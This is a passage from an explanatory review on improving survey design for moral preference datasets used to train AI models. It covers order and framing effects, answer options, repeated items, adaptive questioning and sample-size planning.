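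Oh and Demberg's results separate these two for another bias, the tendency to choose "Case 2". They tested two versions of OLMo, an openly available model. The version trained on example answers chose "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas, and the version then trained further on preference pairs chose it in 96%. The preference data did not create the bias, because it was there before the preference training.

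Preference data could give a model a yes-no bias even when people show no such bias. Annotators might prefer cautious replies, and if cautious replies to moral questions more often begin with "no", a reward model could learn to favour that word. A model may also share a preference with people without having learned it from annotators. For example, it might have learned to favour the young from stories, or from the many articles about the Moral Machine's results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* argues that its exact dilemmas are unlikely to appear in training text, but a model could learn the published preferences without having seen those dilemmas.

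To show that preference data caused a bias, researchers would first have to find the pattern in the data, for example by counting how often the preferred reply begins with "no". They would then train two copies of the same model, one on the original preference pairs and one on a version balanced for that feature, and repeat each run to measure the noise. If the bias appeared or grew only with the original data, the preference data would be the cause. If both copies had it equally, it would come from an earlier training stage or another feature of the pairs. None of these evaluation studies retrained a model this way, and Lee and colleagues leave the role of training stages to future work.

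## Which changes to survey design does the evidence support?

Retraining models to trace a bias to its source is slow and expensive. Survey designers can reduce the need for this by preventing an artifact or by collecting answers in a way that reveals its size. In *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that AI researchers can borrow many of these methods from survey research. They describe four steps in answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the available answers. A survey can go wrong at any step, so no single fix is enough. Most of the evidence comes from political surveys and labelling tasks, not from moral datasets.

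### Rotating positions and wordings

Counterbalancing the position of the options is the easiest fix and among the best supported. It takes a few lines of code, and in the earlier worked example it cut an error of almost eight points to about half a point. Random ordering stops a single order from influencing everyone in the same way but, as Eckman and colleagues point out, it does not eliminate order effects. Each person's answers still depend on the order they saw, which matters when modeling an individual.

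Researchers also need to record the order in which the options appeared and include it in their analysis. According to Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, most researchers who run conjoint surveys ignore which option was on the left, although they could analyse it like any other feature of the pair.

Wording is harder to rotate because there is no complete list of wordings to draw from. The average of the answers to a "save" version and a "kill" version lies between the two, but it isn't necessarily neutral. Designers must also judge whether two wordings ask the same thing. Kern and colleagues give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. The two questions are logical opposites, yet people who won't forbid something are not always willing to say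 they allow it. Using two wordings at least shows how much the answers change with the wording.

### "Treat equally", "cannot decide" and "no opinion"

Bigman and Gray's results strongly support offering "treat equally" wherever equal treatment is a real policy. Survey researchers have long disagreed about a similar-looking option, "no opinion". Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to people with the least education. They concluded that it invites satisficing, in which people who have a view choose "no opinion" to avoid the effort of working out an answer. Many survey organisations now leave it out for this reason.

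Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, retested this advice online with 4,810 Americans. Respondents chose "support" or "oppose" on eight policy questions and could skip any question. A randomly chosen half also had a "don't know" option. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time, while the other half skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. A skip button does not replace a visible "don't know" option. One respondent, asked again about a tax without that option, wrote to the researchers that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

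If "don't know" mainly attracts people who have a view but want to save effort, as one side of the dispute claims, offering it should barely change the balance between support and opposition in the remaining answers. If it attracts people who would otherwise guess, as the other side claims, leaving it out should pull that balance toward 50–50. Across all eight questions, offering "don't know" moved the balance by only about one point, which could be chance. But among people who knew little about politics, it lowered the share who wanted to keep the estate tax from about half to 39%.

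Both sides therefore seem to be right about some people and some questions. Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, sensibly suggests leaving out "no opinion" only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view already. Most people probably have a view on whether to save five lives or one, but fewer have considered whether a self-driving car should save executives over other people.

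Offering a "don't know" option seems to do little harm in labelling tasks. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of annotators chose "don't know" when they could, and the overall distribution of the other labels stayed the same. In another study, annotators marked their labels as uncertain more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also struggled with those texts.

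A moral survey should keep three answers apart, because a model should learn something different from each:

- "Treat equally" is a view about what the car should do. It belongs in the training data as an outcome of its own.
- "Cannot decide" comes from someone who has considered both options and found them close or hard to compare. The models of ties described earlier can use it.
- "No opinion" contains no information about the person's values. Researchers should report how common it is but leave it out when estimating preferences.

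The warning from Krosnick and colleagues applies mainly to the third answer. If a survey offers only one of the three, people will use it for all of them, and some people without an opinion will pick a middle option to avoid admitting it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments about whether AI agents leak private information, shows how easily the distinction is lost. It dropped every annotation marked "unsure" once a review had confirmed it, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but also removes cases that people found difficult.

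Nobody appears to have tested the three answers side by side in a moral survey. Their wording needs testing too, given how much support for equal treatment fell when Bigman and Gray mentioned killing in that option. Replacing "treat equally" with "Stay on course, whoever is in the way" would also make clear to respondents what they are choosing.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating items within a survey shows how often people contradict themselves. Clayton and colleagues replicated eight published conjoint studies in political science, using 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. When people saw the same pair of options again moments later, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time.

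The researchers use repeats to correct the results as well as to check them. Suppose everyone has a preference but reports the opposite one with probability τ (the Greek letter tau). Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − τ)² + τ² = 0.75, which gives τ = 0.146

Slips in both directions shrink every effect by the same factor:

measured AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE = 0.71 × true AMCE

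If Moral Machine users were this inconsistent, the gender effect of 0.12 would be 0.17 after correction. The correction needs only one repeated task per respondent, according to projoint's software guide *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*.

Like confusion, unequal slip rates can distort comparisons between countries and even reverse their order. For example, if two countries have true AMCEs of 0.20 and 0.18 and slip rates of 20% and 10%, their measured AMCEs are 0.12 and 0.14.

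The correction is less secure for moral questions. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people went against their usual choice about 1% of the time on easy cases and about 13% on controversial ones. Applying one slip rate to both would exaggerate the preferences in the easy cases. The formula also assumes that everyone has a preference to report. If half the respondents have firm views and the other half answer at random, two answers will again match 75% of the time, but the measured effect will be half the effect among people with views. An AMCE of 0.12 would mean 0.24 for one half of the population and zero for the other.

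Asking a third time does not help to separate these explanations, because both predict that all three answers will match 62.5% of the time. A fourth answer does:

| Four answers from one person | Everyone slips 14.6% of the time | Half have firm views, half flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 53% | 56% |
| Three against one | 38% | 25% |
| Two against two | 9% | 19% |

Asking someone about the same item more than once can also separate their view of it from a passing lapse. With only one answer, an unusual opinion looks the same as a distraction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as the sum of a true value and three errors, which come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. An extended version lets the true value differ between annotators, and the paper reports evidence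 for each component in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. None of the three errors covers page design, so if everyone sees the same page, its effect becomes part of the value estimated for the item.

A repeated question should swap the sides or use the other wording at least some of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in a later session to look for non-attitudes, varying the wording to look for constructed preferences, and randomizing the order to look for satisficing. They accept that doing all of this for a whole dataset is expensive, and suggest repeating only a small subset.

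Better questions may not eliminate inconsistent answers. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* reports on experiments by Jenke and King in which roughly a quarter of people answered even a well-designed question inconsistently. Designers should therefore plan to measure inconsistency, however carefully they write their questions.

### Several formats for one issue

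The Moral Machine's sliders cast doubt on the preference for high-status characters that its millions of dilemmas had suggested. Asking in two formats can show when a result depends on the format, but not which answer to trust, and it takes more of each respondent's time.

OpenAI has collected several kinds of feedback on the same prompts. In August 2025, it described gathering input from over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also published the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a further dataset from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four chatbot answers. They then rated six criteria, such as whether the answer should take a clear side, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do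 this), and could add their own.

The criteria give reasons for people's preferences, which a ranking alone can't provide. To test them, the researchers had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual pairwise judgments. When the researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt, the higher-scoring answer ranked higher in about 75% of pairs.

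This supports the criteria as a summary of what participants liked, but the two formats are not independent. Participants rated the criteria after ranking the answers, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings. Asking for criteria first in a random half of the sessions would measure this effect. The six ready-made criteria may also have influenced what people wrote. Eckman and colleagues note that when a survey question lists only common examples, people tend to leave out uncommon ones. Hiding the ready-made criteria from some participants would measure their influence.

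Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the data. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, and the shorter one keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. A developer who trains only on it would lose much of the disagreement the survey recorded.

### Do people understand the question?

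Consistency checks don't catch someone who misreads a question the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to find such misreadings, asking a few people to explain in their own words what a question means and how they reached an answer. A small pilot survey then shows where people hesitate, skip questions or give up.

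Eckman and colleagues recommend wording that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. They also recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because respondents rarely click to see them. The Moral Machine hid its written descriptions behind a button, so labels beneath the drawings would have been safer.

Some developers of AI datasets already run tests of this kind. The *PrivacyAlign* team piloted its task in three studies with five annotators each, then simplified the instructions, shortened the sessions and added warnings about contradictory answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had three people check that each of their everyday scenarios posed a real dilemma with two clearly opposed actions, and kept the 2,262 of 2,480 that all three approved. This kind of check removes confusing scenarios, but it does not show whether different respondents interpret the remaining ones the same way.

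Surveys in several languages can use team translation, in which two or more people translate the text separately and then settle their differences with a reviewer. This can catch a sentence that is correct but sounds odd or suggests something the original doesn't. It costs more than a single translation and requires interviews in every language. The confusion among Bago and colleagues' Eastern participants suggests that good translation may not be enough.

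Anchoring vignettes deal with a different problem, response styles on rating scales. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people, who are described identically to everyone. In a 2004 example from Gary King and colleagues, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. But the Chinese respondents also rated the fictional people higher, and correcting for this reversed the order of the two countries.

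Correcting ratings with vignettes assumes that all respondents see the fictional person's situation in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for how much say someone has in government, but people can disagree about how wrong a fictional act is. If respondents in one country rate a lie as worse, they may be using the scale differently or may care more about honesty, and the correction would remove both differences. Vignettes might still help with a less contested quantity, such as how likely an action is to injure someone. They have no obvious use in paired choices, which don't involve a scale.

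### Better samples and longer thought

In a probability sample, researchers select people at random from the whole population. In a quota sample, they accept volunteers until each group reaches its target size. Probability samples are less prone to self-selection, but they cost more and many of the people selected refuse.

Eckman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist is more likely than others to accept a job labelling photographs of bike lanes and to see violations in them. A quota for age or gender would not correct this. Training annotators to judge more alike makes sense for photographs, but in a moral survey it would remove the differences the survey is meant to measure.

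Reweighting is the usual alternative. Eckman (2025) presented a version for training data, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which adjusts the mix of labels to match the mix of people in the population. She noted that it is still unclear which population to use and how to include the weights in training. Some paid annotators give false information about themselves to protect their privacy, which would make any weights less accurate. The experiment by Sana and colleagues is still the best direct evidence that a more balanced group of annotators changes a model, though it relied mainly on one panel.

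A deliberative poll tries to improve the answers as well as the sample. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups with a moderator, and then answers again. The case for deliberation is strongest when people have never thought about the question. Some people in the kidney interviews, for example, changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their choices.

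But there is little evidence that reflection removes artifacts. Making philosophers pause and reflect did not help in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. In discussions, confident speakers and the choice of briefing material can also sway a whole group. Few people can give up a day or a weekend, and those who can may be less typical than the people originally selected.

There is also a dispute about whether a model should learn from the answers people give before or after discussion. Answers given after discussion may be a better guide to what people would endorse on reflection. But a car's rules must be acceptable to people who never attended a discussion, and an ordinary survey measures their views. Researchers can leave the choice open by publishing both sets of answers.

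### Adaptive questions

Adaptive elicitation, also called active learning, uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested it with 193 online workers, who compared policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The workers saw measures of each policy's efficiency and fairness.

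The adaptive method keeps track of every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far, with some allowance for inconsistency. It then picks the next pair to make its final recommendation as good as possible under the least favourable of those weights. Each participant answered both adaptive and random questions, in random order, and could say they were indifferent. At the end, they chose between the policies recommended by the two methods. The adaptive method did 21% better.

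This is good evidence that adaptive questions help when the aim is to recommend a policy to one person. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, warn that adaptive questioning relies on assumptions that moral judgments may violate. In their simulations, the method remained workable when answers were fairly stable and the model had roughly the right form.

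Stability matters because an adaptive method looks for close cases, which is where people in the kidney study wavered most. If each answer matches a person's usual choice 86% of the time, the chance that six answers in a row all do so is

0.86⁶ = 40%

With easy questions and a rate of 99%, it is 94%. A method that treats an early mistaken answer as correct will direct the remaining questions to the wrong place.

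Adaptive selection also conflicts with two other precautions. Eckman and colleagues note that it prevents random ordering, so order effects may not average out. It also gives each person a different mix of cases, and an AMCE depends on that mix. A reasonable compromise is to choose half of each person's questions adaptively and the rest at random, then test the model's predictions on the random half.

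### Publishing the instrument

Researchers can't correct for a survey's design unless they know what respondents saw. Since 2014, American polling firms have been able to join the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, whose members disclose their question wording, answer options, order, recruitment and weighting. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found member firms' polls were more accurate than other polls. This doesn't show that disclosure improves a survey, because careful firms may be more willing to join.

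The same researchers ask AI developers to publish their instructions, examples, test questions, exact prompts and information about the annotators. Kern and colleagues suggest that missing records may explain why other teams had trouble reproducing the labelling of ImageNet, a large image dataset. Eckman gave "Document everything" as the last piece of practical advice in a December 2025 talk.

A moral dataset should record the question wording, the position of the options, the question's place in the sequence and the available answers for every response, rather than rely on a screenshot and a general description. Response time and device type are also useful, though collecting them raises privacy concerns. These details are easy to store during the survey but may be impossible to recover later.

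### A survey of 10,000 people

Suppose researchers have money for 10,000 respondents in one country and want to know whether "save" and "kill" wordings give different results. For answers near 50%, the number of people needed per wording to detect a five-point difference is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

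The researchers also want to compare three answer formats: two options only, the same two plus "treat equally", and a version that also adds "cannot decide" and "no opinion". To compare the wordings within each format, they need six groups:

| Use | People |
|---|---|
| "Save" wording, three formats with 1,570 people each | 4,710 |
| "Kill" wording, three formats with 1,570 people each | 4,710 |
| Interviews before the survey | 80 |
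| Pilot survey | 200 |
| Discussion groups | 300 |
| **Total** | **10,000** |

Testing the effect of option position does not require separate groups. The software can swap the options for a random half of the people in each group and also shuffle the order of the dilemmas. Pooling the six groups then gives 4,710 people per position, enough to detect a difference of 2.9 points. With 3,140 people per format, a comparison of two formats can detect a difference of 3.5 points.

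Each person answers 12 questions. Four are core dilemmas that everyone sees, because the calculation above requires 1,570 answers to the same dilemma under each wording. Seven come at random from a bank of 300, to give a model a wide range of cases. These seven produce 65,940 answers in total, or about 220 per dilemma and 37 in each group. With 37 answers, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the bank is useful for training but not for measuring the effect of wording on a single dilemma.

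The last question repeats one of the core dilemmas with the sides swapped. A week later, the researchers invite 900 randomly chosen people back to answer that dilemma twice more. If 600 return, their sets of four answers will be enough to distinguish occasional mistakes from random answering.

These 600 people also serve as a comparison for the 300 in the discussion groups, who take the survey before and after talking. If 14% of people change sides even without a discussion, as in the trolley study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the comparison could detect a net shift of about seven points. The comparison would be imperfect because people willing to join a discussion may differ from people willing to fill in a second questionnaire.

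The researchers should name their main test before collecting data. Four core dilemmas in three formats allow 12 comparisons of wording. If the comparisons were independent and wording had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. A stricter threshold for every test would guard against this, but it would require about 2,750 people per wording in each format, or 16,500 in total.

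A survey that covers many countries also has fewer respondents in each one. With 1,000 people in each of ten countries and only one answer format, a comparison of wordings within a country could detect only differences of about nine points or more. An international team would do better to test fewer design features in each country and spend some of the money on interviews and translation.

### The fixes compared

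The ratings in this table are judgments about how well each fix handles the problem in a survey. Nobody has tested how most of the fixes affect a trained model.

| Artifact or problem | Fix | Strength of evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and order effects | Random order, recorded for every answer | Strong | Individual answers still shift |
| Framing effects | Two or more wordings | Strong for measuring the effect | The average of two wordings may not be neutral |
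| Forced choice | "Treat equally" option | Strong | People disagree about what equal treatment requires |
| Missing or undecided views | Separate "cannot decide" and "no opinion" options | Mixed | Some people use them to save effort |
| Slips and unstable answers | Repeated items | Strong for detection, moderate for correction | People can be consistently biased |
| Dependence on the answer format | Several formats for one issue | Moderate | No rule shows which format to trust |
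| Unrepresentative respondents | Probability or quota samples | Moderate | Willing participants may differ from everyone else |
| Misunderstanding and poor translation | Interviews, pilots and team translation | Moderate | Some confusion persists |
| Different use of rating scales | Anchoring vignettes | Moderate elsewhere, weak for moral ratings | People may disagree about the vignettes themselves |
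| Unconsidered answers | Deliberation | Weak for removing artifacts | Fewer and less typical people take part |
| Too few answers per person | Adaptive questions | Moderate for individual recommendations | Unstable answers and order effects can mislead the method |
| Unknown survey design | Published record of the instrument | Indirect | It makes correction possible but removes nothing |
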